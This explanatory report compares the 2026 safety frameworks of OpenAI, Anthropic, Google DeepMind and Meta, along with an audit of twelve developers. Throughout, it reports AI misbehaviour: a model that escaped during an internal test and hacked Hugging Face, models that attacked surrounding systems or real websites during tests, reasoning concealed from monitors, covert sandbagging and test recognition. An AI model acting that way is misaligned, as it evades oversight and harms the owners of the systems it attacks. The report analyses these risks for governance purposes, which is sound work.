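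OpenAI confirmed the rating on 1 September in OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026). It released the model two days later, along with OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), a long report on the safety tests. The ratings in the three tracked categories were:

| Tracked category | Astra's rating | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity | Critical | Automated tests and attacks on real software, supervised by experts |
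| Biological and chemical | High, as a precaution | Above the indicative score in three of four tests for High, and in none of four for Critical |
| AI self-improvement | Below High | Solved 78% of tasks based on real research bugs, which was below the indicative score for High |

In the hacking tests, OpenAI's experts supervised Astra but were not allowed to give it ideas. The model found previously unknown flaws in a widely used web browser and in an operating system, and turned them into working attacks. It needed 29 hours for a version of the browser that turned out to lack some protections, and another 12 for the official release.

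Astra scored 100% on a public benchmark of known flaws, but OpenAI suspected that the score was too high because the model had learned about some of the flaws in training. The security company Irregular found that Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges based on real software and hardware, compared with 34 for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. But Irregular saw no successful attack on a target with all its defences in place.

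The Critical threshold refers to "many" hardened systems, so OpenAI could have used Irregular's results to argue for a lower rating. It didn't, which suggests it applied the threshold cautiously even though this delayed its own product.

### The safeguards and the decision to release

OpenAI identified two dangers. Criminals could use Astra to attack computer systems, or the model could carry out an attack that nobody had requested. To limit misuse, OpenAI trained the model to refuse harmful requests, added automated monitors that can block answers, and planned to restrict or ban suspicious accounts. It reserved the strongest hacking functions for vetted users who defend computer systems. In OpenAI's tests, the model completed 2.4% of requests to write a demonstration attack under ordinary access and 92% under vetted access.

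OpenAI relied mainly on better training to prevent unrequested attacks, with a second layer of monitors that can stop the model's work. OpenAI says that in a test based on July's Hugging Face hack, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to attack surrounding systems in 56% of runs and Astra never did. But it later added to the system card that a lack of failures in such tests doesn't establish that the model is reliable elsewhere.

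Astra was better than the previous model at controlling what its written reasoning revealed, which makes monitoring harder. OpenAI concluded that it probably couldn't reliably catch Astra if the model covertly tried to sandbag, or deliberately underperform. OpenAI based this on tests in which it told the model to underperform, so it isn't evidence that Astra does so on its own. But the finding weakens confidence in the ratings for biology and self-improvement, where a low score counts as reassuring.

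The safeguards could also mistakenly interrupt ordinary users' legitimate tasks, including some unrelated to computer security, according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026).

It is less clear whether OpenAI followed its own framework. In April 2025, it expected to update the framework before any model reached the Critical level, but it released Astra under version 2. That version required OpenAI to halt development until it had specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard. OpenAI paused some work and continued other work under tighter controls. It then described the safeguards it had built and judged that they "sufficiently minimize the risk of severe harm".

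In OpenAI's defence, safeguards designed for a real model are probably better than any it could have specified a year earlier without one, and stopping all work would also have stopped safety tests. But OpenAI does not appear to have published a general Critical standard, so outsiders can't check the safeguards against requirements set in advance. The standard for the lower level, High, had the same problem. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a forum critique, called it "super vague" and said the level of assurance it required was very unclear.

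The system card makes the bar for severe harm somewhat less certain. One of OpenAI's three catastrophic hacking scenarios was an intrusion into international financial systems with "multibillion-dollar consequences". A loss of $5 billion would fit that description, but the framework's bar is hundreds of billions. OpenAI may be right to plan for smaller attacks, but then the published figure isn't a strict boundary.

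### The announced rewrite

The Hugging Face hack revealed a weakness in a framework built mainly around decisions to release models. OpenAI believes that the safeguards on its public products would have prevented the hack, but the agents responsible were part of an internal test. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that OpenAI had not been monitoring the model that escaped. Jakub Pachocki, the company's chief scientist, said OpenAI had underestimated what the model could do.

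After the hack, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks. In reinforcement learning, a model learns from scores for its attempts at tasks. OpenAI held back its largest planned training run for longer and restarted it on 28 August. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, estimated that the new monitoring used about 20% as much computing power as the model activity it monitored. If the monitors detect a serious problem, staff are expected to pause the work unless they can establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm.

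In the same post, OpenAI said it would change the Preparedness Framework to bring together monitoring, alignment and security across training and release. The change would probably give more weight to autonomy and undermining safeguards, which are only research categories in version 2. In the post, OpenAI did not propose adding discrimination, job losses or other societal harms.

OpenAI does not appear to have published a new version by early December 2026, so the April 2025 text remains in force. On 28 September, OpenAI argued in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that developers should have to document the safety of any frontier reinforcement learning run before continuing it. Ideally, the documents would be "safety cases", structured arguments of the kind used in aviation and nuclear power. OpenAI said it was still working on a framework for these practices. Its *Managing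 frontier AI risk* followed on 18 November and covers research, internal use and public release in turn.

Reports conflict about OpenAI's preparedness team, which does much of this work. According to *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026), the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded the team at the end of July. OpenAI denied this and said that research leaders for hacking, biology and chemistry, and AI self-improvement all reported to its head of safety, Saachi Jain. The newspaper has not withdrawn its report. In both accounts, senior staff within existing teams are now responsible for areas such as biology and hacking.

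The Safety Advisory Group still reviewed Astra's safeguards before the September release, so the formal procedure remained in place after the reorganisation. The dispute matters more for dangers that span several categories. A model that is both good at hacking and hard to monitor is more dangerous than either rating suggests, and specialists who each study one category could miss the combination.

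## Anthropic's capability thresholds

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, also keeps a list of catastrophic risks separate from the documents it writes for regulators. The list is in its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), a voluntary framework in force since 8 July 2026. The policy's web page still listed 3.4 as the current version when Anthropic updated the page on 2 December.

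The policy sets four capability thresholds, none of them for hacking. Until February 2026, Anthropic promised not to train or deploy dangerous models without adequate safeguards. Its current commitments are weaker. It publishes regular reports on whether the risks are acceptable, and it promises to delay its models only in certain situations that depend on its competitors. In November 2026, it announced it had met the threshold for automated research.

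### The four thresholds

| Threshold | When AI reaches it | Anthropic's own plan |
|---|---|---|
| Known chemical or biological weapons | It significantly helps people with basic technical training, such as a science degree, to make or obtain such a weapon and use it | Keep filters, access controls and security at least as strong as they are now |
| Novel chemical or biological weapons | It replaces the world-leading specialist whom a well-funded team would otherwise have to recruit | Extend those protections to more uses, and advise policymakers on detection and response |
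| Misaligned AI in high-stakes settings | People rely on it heavily, it has access to sensitive assets, and it could plausibly commit sabotage that makes a later global catastrophe much more likely | Report on its abilities, its behaviour and how staff monitor it |
| Automated research and development (R&D) | It replaces the research staff or doubles the pace of AI progress | Pursue much stronger security, log all critical AI development, and publish reports with outside review |

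For novel weapons, Anthropic considers whether a model could help a team with millions of dollars and recent PhD graduates cause an event at least as bad as COVID-19. It compares what the team could do with the model to what it could do with only the best AI of 2023, so the baseline doesn't rise with each release. In its system card for Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic treated the model as able to help with known weapons but judged it below the threshold for novel ones. It said the judgement about novel weapons was much less clear than for earlier models. Nuclear and radiological weapons, which earlier versions of the policy grouped with chemical and biological ones, are not in the table.

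The misalignment threshold depends on how people use a model as well as on what it can do. A model that helps with homework might be below the threshold, but would be closer to it if it wrote the code that trains its successor. Anthropic expects the danger to be greatest inside AI companies at first, because a model there could tamper with later models or with the evidence about their safety.

### Where hacking is handled

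OpenAI delayed Astra because of its hacking ability, but Anthropic's policy sets no level of hacking ability that requires stronger safeguards. Anthropic addresses the risk outside the policy by publishing test results in its system cards and restricting access. It reported in one system card that Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 were better at hacking than any model it had previously released. According to its November 2026 announcement, Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 are the same underlying model, but the generally available Fable has strong cybersecurity safeguards, and organisations in fields such as cybersecurity must apply to use Mythos.

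The system card also links to a separate Frontier Compliance Framework. A framework written to comply with California's SB 53 has to cover catastrophic cyberattacks, because the law requires large developers to plan for them.

In his commentary *Anthropic Risk Report*, Zvi Mowshowitz finds it odd to leave hacking out of the core threats. He understands the argument that it isn't catastrophic enough on its own, but thinks developers have to deal with it in practice. Hacking can count under the misalignment threshold if a model attacks systems on its own initiative, but a criminal who uses Claude to attack a power grid does not clearly come under any of the four thresholds.

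### Replacing the staff or doubling the pace

Anthropic will consider the R&D threshold met in either of two cases. One is that its models could do the work of all its research scientists and research engineers for no more than five times what those employees cost.

In the other, AI capabilities improve at double the normal rate. Anthropic illustrates this with a year in which developers use three times as much computing power and improve their algorithms threefold:

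- Normal progress in one year: 3 × 3 = 9-fold
- Normal progress in two years: 9 × 9 = 81-fold

Doubling the rate means fitting two years of progress into one, so the yearly gain rises from 9-fold to about 81-fold, not to 18-fold.

This test is harder to meet than it may seem, because AI researchers could speed up work on algorithms much more easily than the construction of data centres. If computing power still grew only threefold, algorithms would have to improve 27-fold to reach an 81-fold total, which means making three years of normal algorithmic progress in one. Anthropic also notes that doubling researchers' productivity would not necessarily double the rate of progress.

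To meet the threshold, progress must be twice as fast as Anthropic would expect without significant help from AI, and twice as fast as the fastest progress it has seen without such help over at least three generations of models. Automation must also plausibly be a substantial cause, so that the trend would lead to even faster progress. Anthropic can declare the threshold met if it either observes or expects such a doubling.

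Anthropic has revised this test twice since February. It explained in April that the original wording could be read as a doubling of researchers' productivity. The July revision excluded AI that only offsets a slowdown. Suppose a chip shortage would have cut yearly progress to threefold, but AI tools kept it at ninefold. AI would have doubled the rate by fitting two years of threefold progress into one (3 × 3 = 9), but the threshold would not be met because progress was no faster than before. Anthropic reasons that such a trend might simply continue. That is sensible for a test meant to detect runaway acceleration, though progress could speed up sharply once the shortage ended.

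### Why Anthropic changed its promise

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) was a public commitment "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without measures to keep the risk acceptable. Anthropic replaced this commitment in version 3.0, on 24 February 2026. The policy now separates what the company plans to do regardless of its competitors from what it thinks the whole industry should do. For example, Anthropic recommends that a developer with automated research be able to make a strong case that even malicious employees could not use its models to cause a catastrophe, but Anthropic doesn't promise to meet that standard alone.

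Anthropic justifies the change by citing a collective action problem. It argues that the danger to society depends on what all developers do. If a careful developer paused, developers with the weakest safeguards would set the pace, and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research.

Whether a pause by a careful developer reduces total risk depends on how many of its customers move to less careful developers. Suppose, with invented numbers, that three developers have equal shares of the market. The careful one adds 1 unit of risk and the other two add 3 each, for a total of 7. If the careful developer pauses, the total rises to 9 if all its customers move to the others and falls to 6 if none do. The pause reduces the total as long as fewer than a third of the customers move.

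The example leaves out the effect of a pause on other developers and on governments. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), argues that rivals copy responsible practices because these attract good employees and sometimes customers. If he is right, some rivals might also copy a pause, which would weaken the case against pausing unilaterally. But a pause costs far more than most safety practices, so rivals would have less reason to copy it.

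Anthropic still makes some promises about delay. They concern "highly capable" models, meaning those that cross the R&D threshold:

| Situation | Anthropic's commitment |
|---|---|
| It has such a model or soon will, and clearly no competitor is close | Delay as needed until it can strongly argue that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it loses its lead |
| All competitors with such models have strong safeguards | Match or exceed their safeguards, and delay until it does |
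| One competitor adopts a much better safeguard that Anthropic could afford | Make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily delay |

None of these commitments would require a delay if several companies were close together and one of them was careless, which is when an unconditional promise would have made the most difference.

### The charge of broken promises

Such policies were originally meant to commit a company in advance to what it would do if a model reached a given level of danger. Mowshowitz argues that companies should honour their thresholds even when they think a particular case shouldn't count, because otherwise they will find reasons to make exceptions as they hurry to release models. He accepts that a company may relax a rule on good evidence, but thinks the bar for doing so should be much higher. He now expects any leading developer whose model crosses a threshold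 in a seemingly harmless way to change the threshold or ignore the event.

The timing of version 3.0 gives this criticism some support. Two weeks before its release, Anthropic said it was becoming increasingly difficult to rule out that its models had crossed the lower of its two R&D thresholds at the time, for automating entry-level research. The current table has no equivalent threshold. Anthropic also acknowledged that the situation it feared, in which it paused while careless rivals went ahead, had not yet arisen when it gave up the promise.

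Anthropic replies that it always intended the policy to change as it learned more, and that keeping the old promise could have made the world less safe. Since version 3.1, the policy has also made explicit that the company may pause whenever it thinks this appropriate. Mowshowitz thinks that Anthropic and OpenAI have so far made good decisions about what to release, and he expects them to hold back an obviously dangerous model even if it technically falls below a threshold. But he is trusting the companies' judgement, and the earlier promise was valuable because outsiders didn't have to rely on it.

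### How a Risk Report argues that a model is safe

Earlier versions of the policy listed the controls required at each "AI Safety Level". Anthropic came to see these lists as too rigid for future models, though it still uses the levels to describe its current safeguards. It now publishes a Risk Report every three to six months. For each threat, Anthropic has to estimate the residual risk in the report and explain whether the benefits justify it.

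Anthropic can justify going ahead partly by arguing that other developers' models already pose much of the risk. If it does, it must compare its models and safeguards with theirs and get approval from its board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that helps choose the board. Anthropic also promises to acknowledge when a model poses a significant absolute risk, even if the model adds little to the industry's total.

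Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) of August covers models in use on 15 July, including one called Model 2 that it had no plans to release. For misalignment, Anthropic multiplies three quantities: the probability that a model is misaligned, the harm that would follow, and the share of that harm that safeguards would fail to prevent. It judges them in words:

| Type of misalignment | Probability or expected harm | Would safeguards prevent a catastrophe? |
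|---|---|---|
| Known | Low expected harm | Likely |
| Unknown and severe, in many situations | Very unlikely | Somewhat likely |
| Unknown and severe, only in particular situations | Low expected harm | Likely |

Much of the argument also depends on the claim that the models are unlikely to have "strong covert capabilities", such as the ability to conceal their reasoning or actions. Anthropic says in the report's limitations that these abilities may be stronger than it believes, and that models may recognise tests more often than it thinks.

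The quantities also depend on each other. Suppose there is a 1 in 1,000 chance of severe, widespread, undetected misalignment, and safeguards would normally prevent 70% of the harm. The expected harm is then 0.001 × 0.3, or 0.03% of the full harm. But a model that had fooled its testers might fool its monitors too. If the safeguards prevented nothing, the expected harm would be more than three times as high. Mowshowitz rejects Anthropic's "somewhat likely" for this reason.

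Anthropic raised its overall rating for misalignment from "very low" in February to "low" in August. It attributed its greater uncertainty to incidents in cybersecurity tests. According to Mowshowitz, Claude had hacked real websites in three of the tests, and Anthropic found out only when the events at OpenAI prompted it to review old tests.

The rating for automated R&D stayed at "low", according to rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). Anthropic concluded that the threshold had not been met, but it was less confident than before because its most concrete tests "no longer capture increases in models' capabilities", according to the report as quoted in Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). Mowshowitz notes that Model 2 scored 62.8% on a test of how well models could substitute for Anthropic's researchers, compared with 50.3%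 for Mythos 5.

### Eleven months without filters

In *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, Constantin (2026) says the most serious disclosure in the August report concerned known biological weapons. From May 2025 to April 2026, the filters that block help with such weapons did not run on the platforms where contractors gave feedback on Claude. About 50,000 people had access and produced around 133 million exchanges. A setting meant for internal use had switched off both the filters and the logs that would have revealed the problem.

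Anthropic later had another Claude model search the conversations, and the model marked 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Anthropic's own teams had produced 757 of these, and all but 62 of the rest came from deliberate attempts to test the safeguards. Even so, Anthropic concluded that before April 2026 a malicious person could probably have got a suitable job with one of its contractors. It retroactively worsened its February rating of this risk.

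A list of required controls would probably not have revealed this problem, since the filters existed and worked for ordinary users. The policy requires each Risk Report to discuss any differences between the safeguards and the previous report's description of them, but a report can disclose a failure only after someone has found it. The February report assessed the risk while the filters were still off.

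### Who checks the reports

Anthropic must get a full outside review only if a report covers a highly capable model and omits information that readers need to judge the risk. The Long-Term Benefit Trust can also request a review, though Mowshowitz notes that it had not done so for the August report.

METR, a research organisation that evaluates frontier models, has reviewed parts of both reports. In May, METR (2026) found that the February report did not adequately support its conclusion about automated R&D. In October, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) described a fairly light review based only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication, but it removed nothing and the reviewers did not change their conclusions.

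Anthropic also gave METR extensive non-public data for its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on 5 November. METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but thought those models might plausibly have crossed the R&D threshold already. METR and Anthropic disagreed on this despite having similar evidence, which shows how much room for judgement the test leaves.

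### The threshold met in November

Five days later, Anthropic told investors in a stock market filing that it had met the R&D threshold. It based the decision on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, "rather than on what we have observed from current models" (quoted in Zinner, 2026, *Derived from Lagging Indicators*). The day before the filing, Anthropic had written in the system card for Mythos 5.2 that this model probably did not meet the threshold. Zinner points out that both statements can be true, because the system card was about a single model, while the filing was about where the company's research is heading.

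It is less clear which duties follow. A Risk Report requires outside review if it covers a model over the threshold, and Anthropic had not said that any existing model was. The commitment to delay if Anthropic is clearly in the lead also covers models it will "imminently develop", so that commitment could apply sooner, but Anthropic would need clear evidence that no competitor was close behind.

Eadicicco (2026) reported in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* that Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models on 30 November so that safety and security measures could keep up. Amodei still considers a halt to AI development infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. He wants legislation that would require risk assessments, audits and evaluators embedded in companies, limit how fast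 AI can improve itself, and slow frontier development.

The pause shows that Anthropic is willing to hold back products without waiting for its competitors. However, the danger that the R&D threshold addresses comes largely from models that a company uses internally to build their successors, and pausing general release does not stop that work.

### Catastrophe in its plain meaning

Anthropic uses "catastrophic risk" in its "plain meaning", for the most severe harms, such as threats to human existence or the fundamental destabilisation of global systems. It sets no minimum number of deaths or amount of damage. A chemical attack that killed 60 people could meet California's definition of catastrophic risk without being a catastrophe in Anthropic's sense.

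Anthropic leaves legal definitions out of the policy and deals with them in separate compliance documents because it wants the policy to focus on the risks it considers most important rather than on every legal obligation. As with OpenAI's two frameworks, the voluntary document is probably harder to enforce than the legal ones.

Anthropic says it also considers non-catastrophic risks important, and it addresses them through its usage policy and its research on societal impacts. A usage policy can forbid customers from committing the invoice fraud described in the first section, and research can measure discrimination or job losses. Neither has a threshold at which Anthropic must strengthen its safeguards or explain in a Risk Report why the harm is acceptable.

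Anthropic wants to track automated R&D partly because rapid progress in fields such as energy, robotics and weapons could disrupt the global balance of power, a harm that other lists often treat as societal. Its policy does not mention unemployment as a reason for the threshold, although AI that could replace Anthropic's entire research staff would meet it.

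## Google DeepMind's framework and an audit of twelve developers

Google DeepMind organises its safety framework around dangerous abilities that a model might acquire, as OpenAI and Anthropic do. Meta starts from disasters it wants to prevent and works back to the abilities that could cause them. Neither Google DeepMind's framework nor Meta's has a level for discrimination or job losses. An audit of twelve developers' frameworks, published in December 2025, found that most give little or no explanation for the risks they leave out.

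### Google's critical and tracked levels

Google DeepMind published the first version of its *Frontier Safety Framework* in May 2024 and has revised it three times. Version 3.1 (Google, 2026) is dated 17 April 2026. It was still the newest version in late September, according to Rijo (2026) in *Google raises security to level 2+ for 3 types of dangerous AI*. In October, Google applied it to a new model in the *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026).

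Most of the framework concerns "critical capability levels". Google identifies the main foreseeable ways a model could cause severe harm, and sets each level at the minimum abilities the model would need to cause that harm if there were no safeguards. Version 3.1 added "tracked capability levels" for harm that is significant but not severe.

| Area | Kind of level | A model reaches it when | Recommended security |
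|---|---|---|---|
| CBRN | Tracked | It helps people with low to medium resources enough to create a material risk of attacks that do significant but not severe harm | None stated |
| CBRN | Critical | It helps the same people enough to add expected harm on a severe scale | 2+ |
| Hacking | Critical | It helps enough with high-impact cyberattacks to add expected harm on a severe scale | 2+ |
| Harmful manipulation | Critical (exploratory) | It can systematically change beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes situations, adding expected harm on a severe scale | 2+ |
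| Misalignment | Tracked | It understands its situation and evades basic oversight well enough that Google can't rule out its significantly undermining human control | None stated |
| AI research: acceleration | Critical | Its use has made AI progress substantially faster than in the past | 3 |
| AI research: automation | Critical | It can do all the work of any Google team that improves AI, at roughly comparable cost | 4 |

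The two CBRN levels differ only in the scale of harm, and neither definition includes a number of deaths. Google acknowledges that its assessments often involve some subjective analysis.

Google's automation level is harder to reach than Anthropic's research threshold with respect to cost. AI that could replace the research staff at three times their cost would meet Anthropic's threshold, which allows up to five times, but probably not Google's.

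The security levels describe how well Google should protect a model's weights from theft or tampering. They follow a scale from the research organisation RAND, except for level 2+, which Google defined to cover disloyal insiders and well-resourced groups that don't work for a state. Google recommends more protection for a model that can automate AI research than for one that can help make a biological weapon. It reasons that a thief with enough computing power could use the AI-research model to develop far more powerful ones, while the people the weapons model would help most probably couldn't steal it. The argument about weapons is weaker, because a more capable group could steal the model and publish it.

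### From a test result to a safeguard

Before the first external release of a model that is unusually capable in an area such as biology, Google runs "early warning evaluations" based on specific threat scenarios. Testers give the model the kind of tools and computing power that users might add. Google also sets an "alert threshold" slightly below each critical level, to warn that a model may reach that level before the next full assessment.

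If the model crosses the alert threshold, experts estimate how close it is to the critical level, and Google draws up a response plan. The plan usually adds safeguards. But if the experts think the model is still far from the critical level and the risk is acceptable, Google may adjust the alert threshold instead.

A model that reaches the critical level needs safeguards such as training to refuse dangerous requests, monitoring, and identity checks for users. Google tests the safeguards and writes a safety case, which an internal governance body must accept before release. A model at a tracked level requires an assessment of the remaining risk but no safety case.

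Google assesses a model's ability to automate AI research differently from its potential for misuse. Criminals might work harder than Google's testers to bring out a model's hacking ability, so those tests have to be cautious. Google doesn't expect outsiders to work harder than it does at automating AI research, so it can also look at how much its own research has sped up. It requires safeguards at the misuse levels only for external release, but for AI research it also requires them for risky internal uses.

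Google DeepMind uses two baselines for misuse. To decide whether a model has reached a capability level, it compares what people could do with the model to what they could do without generative AI. To decide whether the remaining risk is acceptable, it can also consider which other models are publicly available. If a rival has released an equally capable model with weak safeguards, Google DeepMind can conclude that its own release adds little risk. Unlike the first baseline, this one changes as companies release models, so two companies with equally dangerous models could each cite the other's to justify its own release.

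Google has tightened its approach to misalignment since version 3.0 of its framework, which gave only illustrative levels and no rules for accepting the risk. Once a model reaches the new tracked level, Google periodically reassesses the risk and, if it finds the risk of internal use unacceptable, adds safeguards such as monitoring the model's written reasoning. Still, it seems lenient to require no safety case for a model that might significantly undermine human control.

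Outsiders would find it hard to check most of these decisions. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an independent analysis with the same name as the framework, approves of the tracked levels but criticises the reliance on internal judgement and calls the new governance section "thin". That section is one paragraph long and doesn't name the body that accepts or rejects a risk.

### Meta works back from disasters

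Meta's original Frontier AI Framework is no longer in force. Meta's *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI* (2026) announced its replacement on 8 April 2026. Version 2, now called Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, adds loss of control and appears to be the current version. It lists eight outcomes that Meta wants to prevent:

| Area | Catastrophic outcomes |
|---|---|
| Hacking | Mass casualties or significant financial loss from cheaper or easier cyberattacks; from automated attacks on unknown flaws in popular software; or from fraud, extortion and scams on a large scale |
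| Chemical and biological weapons | Less skilled people obtain known medium-impact weapons; skilled people obtain high-impact weapons; skilled people develop new high-impact biological weapons |
| Loss of control | People can no longer evaluate an AI system's safety before deployment, or monitor its behaviour in use |

For each outcome, Meta writes threat scenarios, identifies the abilities a model would need to contribute to them, and tests for those abilities. In the scenario for unknown software flaws, a model finds and exploits flaws that would take a team of human experts at least a month. It does this at far lower cost or in far less time than anyone could without frontier AI.

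Testing for this scenario begins with simple hacking puzzles. If a model has less than a 75% chance of solving a puzzle within ten attempts in every category, Meta rates its risk "moderate or lower". This threshold is sensitive because, if the attempts are independent, a model that succeeds on only 13% of attempts has about a 75% chance of at least one success in ten (1 − 0.87¹⁰ ≈ 0.75).

Meta provisionally rates a model that reaches 75% as "high" risk and doesn't deploy it until harder tests are complete. If the model can exploit a critical flaw in popular real-world software, Meta keeps the high rating and can deploy the model only with safeguards that reduce the risk to moderate or lower.

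In Meta's example of a standard for such safeguards, a model should give safe answers on one test of biological questions at least 80% of the time, and at least 40% of the time when testers use typical methods of getting around its safeguards. A model could therefore meet this standard while giving unsafe answers up to 60% of the time under attack, although Meta says it may demand more of riskier models.

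The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Biosafety Thresholds* (2025) distinguishes capability thresholds, like Google's, from outcome-based thresholds, like Meta's, which start from threat scenarios. In practice the two overlap, because Google also uses scenarios and Meta also tests abilities. The clearest difference is that Meta publishes more of the steps between a test score and a decision, so outsiders have a better chance of predicting what it will do.

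Meta's criteria for including an outcome closely resemble OpenAI's, except that Meta has no separate criterion for measurability. Meta states that some catastrophic harms "may unfold gradually or be partially remediable" and that it handles those outside the framework, so a harm that Meta considers catastrophic can have no threshold if it is gradual.

Meta's safety framework is more likely than most to cover the invoice fraud from the first section, because Meta lists large-scale scams as a possible catastrophe. Meta doesn't say how much money victims would have to lose for a scam to qualify.

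Meta departs from its usual method when it analyses loss of control. It considers many of the eventual disasters unforeseeable, so it treats the failure of a control mechanism as the outcome to prevent. Testers can then measure, for example, whether a model can recognise a test or disable a monitor, without predicting what the model would do next.

The new version is more permissive about continuing development once a model reaches the critical threshold. The old instruction was to stop development. The new one is "Develop with Mitigations", so work can continue if Meta considers the catastrophic risk acceptable. However, more models can now reach the threshold, because a model qualifies if its continued development could "substantially contribute" to a threat scenario, even if it wouldn't uniquely enable one.

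### Other developers' lists

Twelve companies had published safety frameworks by late 2025, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*. The table shows 2025 versions from three of them and from a Chinese laboratory. Later versions may differ.

| Developer | Version | Risk categories |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | February 2025 | CBRN weapons; offensive cyber operations; advanced autonomy |
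| Amazon | February 2025 | CBRN weapons; offensive cyber operations; automated AI research |
| xAI | August 2025 | Malicious use, including biological and chemical weapons and cyberattacks; loss of control |
| Shanghai AI Laboratory, with Concordia AI | July 2025 | Misuse; loss of control; accidents; systemic risks |

The three American lists are nearly the same. The Shanghai list is broader and, like China's national framework, includes wide effects on society alongside loss of control.

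When the auditors made their list, few Chinese companies had published a framework of their own. Zhipu AI, Minimax and 01.AI had promised at the 2024 AI summit in Seoul to publish one but had not done so, and Alibaba and DeepSeek had made no such promise. Zhipu, also known as Z.AI, has since worked with Concordia AI on the open-weight framework described in the first section.

### What the auditors scored

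Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, scored the twelve companies on 65 criteria. They work or worked at SaferAI, an organisation that studies AI risk management. They took the criteria from an earlier proposal that adapts standards from industries such as aviation and nuclear power, and gave more weight to those they considered more important.

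Anthropic scored highest with 34%, followed by OpenAI (33%), the Emirati company G42 (24%), Meta (21%) and Google DeepMind (20%). Microsoft and Amazon each scored 18%, and xAI and NVIDIA each scored 16%. Magic, Naver and Cohere scored lowest, with 11%, 10% and 8% respectively.

| Area | Median score | Best company | Score if one company adopted every best practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identifying risks | 16% | OpenAI, 32% | 47% |
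| Analysing and evaluating risks | 17% | OpenAI, 28% | 39% |
| Reducing risks | 21% | Anthropic, 41% | 54% |
| Governance | 20% | Anthropic, 49% | 75% |
| Overall | 18% | Anthropic, 34% | 54% |

A company could therefore score three times the median just by copying what its competitors already promise. Companies have the most room to improve in governance, where they can borrow from other industries. Even the combined best practices score only 39% for risk analysis, which suggests that some necessary methods don't exist yet.

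### How one score arises

One criterion is whether a company has described, at least in words, the most risk it will accept in each area. The company could give a number of deaths for biological weapons, a sum of money for cyberattacks, or a scenario. The auditors chose one of seven scores, from 0% for no mention to 100% for an exemplary treatment.

- **Meta got 75%** because it described the outcomes it wanted to prevent in each area, including widespread economic damage from scams.
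- **xAI got 50%.** It set a limit for misuse of more than 100 deaths or $1 billion in damage, but none for loss of control.
- **Google DeepMind got 10%.** It referred to a "heightened risk of severe harm" without defining the terms, and exempted misalignment.

One researcher proposed the score, and others checked it for consistency across companies. The auditors then combined it with related criteria. One criterion was whether the company's risk tolerance includes both severity and probability, and no company scored above 10% on it. Another was whether the company sought outside advice on how much risk to accept, and almost all scored zero. With these criteria included, Meta had the highest total of the twelve for setting a risk tolerance, at 22%.

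The scores depend only on what the frameworks promise. That explains why Meta narrowly beat Google DeepMind here, whereas AI Lab Watch, another project that looked at a wider range of safety work, gave Google 20% and Meta 5%. A company also may not do what it promises. For example, xAI released Grok 4 without a model card, despite having promised to share test results. Conversely, a company with good practices but a vague framework would score too low.

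SaferAI, which conducted the audit, also helped write G42's framework, which came third. It discloses this and has published its reasons for every score, so readers can check whether it was too generous to G42.

### The weakest areas

Almost every company scored zero for looking for new kinds of risk. Nine of the twelve monitor between two and four areas, and most don't explain why they chose them. Only Anthropic, OpenAI and G42 scored above 10% for justifying what they leave out. Cohere said it excluded nuclear weapons and autonomous AI because research on these dangers was still immature, but few others gave a reason. If companies neither look for new categories nor explain the missing ones, their lists are likely to stay focused on the same catastrophic risks.

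The audit does little to correct this, because a company could cover all four expected areas without mentioning discrimination. Those areas are CBRN weapons, hacking, harmful manipulation and automated AI research. Google DeepMind was the only company to cover all four.

Safeguards against loss of control were also weak, with a median score of 6%. Independent oversight was weak too. Seven companies scored zero for internal audits, and none promised not to interfere with the findings of external evaluators. Stelling and colleagues conclude that the frameworks may work better as internal tools than as a way for outsiders to hold companies to account.

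Several of the documents behind these scores are now out of date. Anthropic earned part of its score with a promise to pause training if its safeguards fell short, but it replaced that promise in February 2026. Google has since added rules for accepting misalignment risk. Meta's figures of 80% and 40% for safe answers are the kind of measurable safeguard standard that the auditors rarely found. The auditors' revised paper mentions Anthropic's new policy but doesn't score it.

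### Why the analysis is hard

Some low scores reflect problems that no company could solve alone. Ziosi and colleagues divide the open problems in frontier AI risk management into those where experts disagree about the science, those where AI practice conflicts with established standards, and those where people agree on what to do but don't do it. Two of the auditors, Malcolm Murray and Henry Papadatos, are among the paper's many authors, so its agreement with the audit isn't fully independent.

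The lack of probabilities is mostly a scientific problem. Nuclear engineers can trace an accident back to its possible causes and forward to its possible consequences, and they have decades of data on how often parts fail. For the rarest and most severe AI risks, analysts may have to rely on experts' estimates, and Ziosi and colleagues find that the limits of this method are understudied. Test results don't supply the missing probabilities either, because a small change in a prompt can alter a score, and isolated tests often fail to predict behaviour in complicated real situations.

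Unclear risk tolerance is more a failure of practice than of science. A public regulator sets the limits in American aviation, but AI companies apply their own thresholds in different ways. Many also leave out the safety margin that the EU's code requires. A company wouldn't need any new science to state how many expected deaths it would accept, though it would have obvious reasons not to want to publish the figure.

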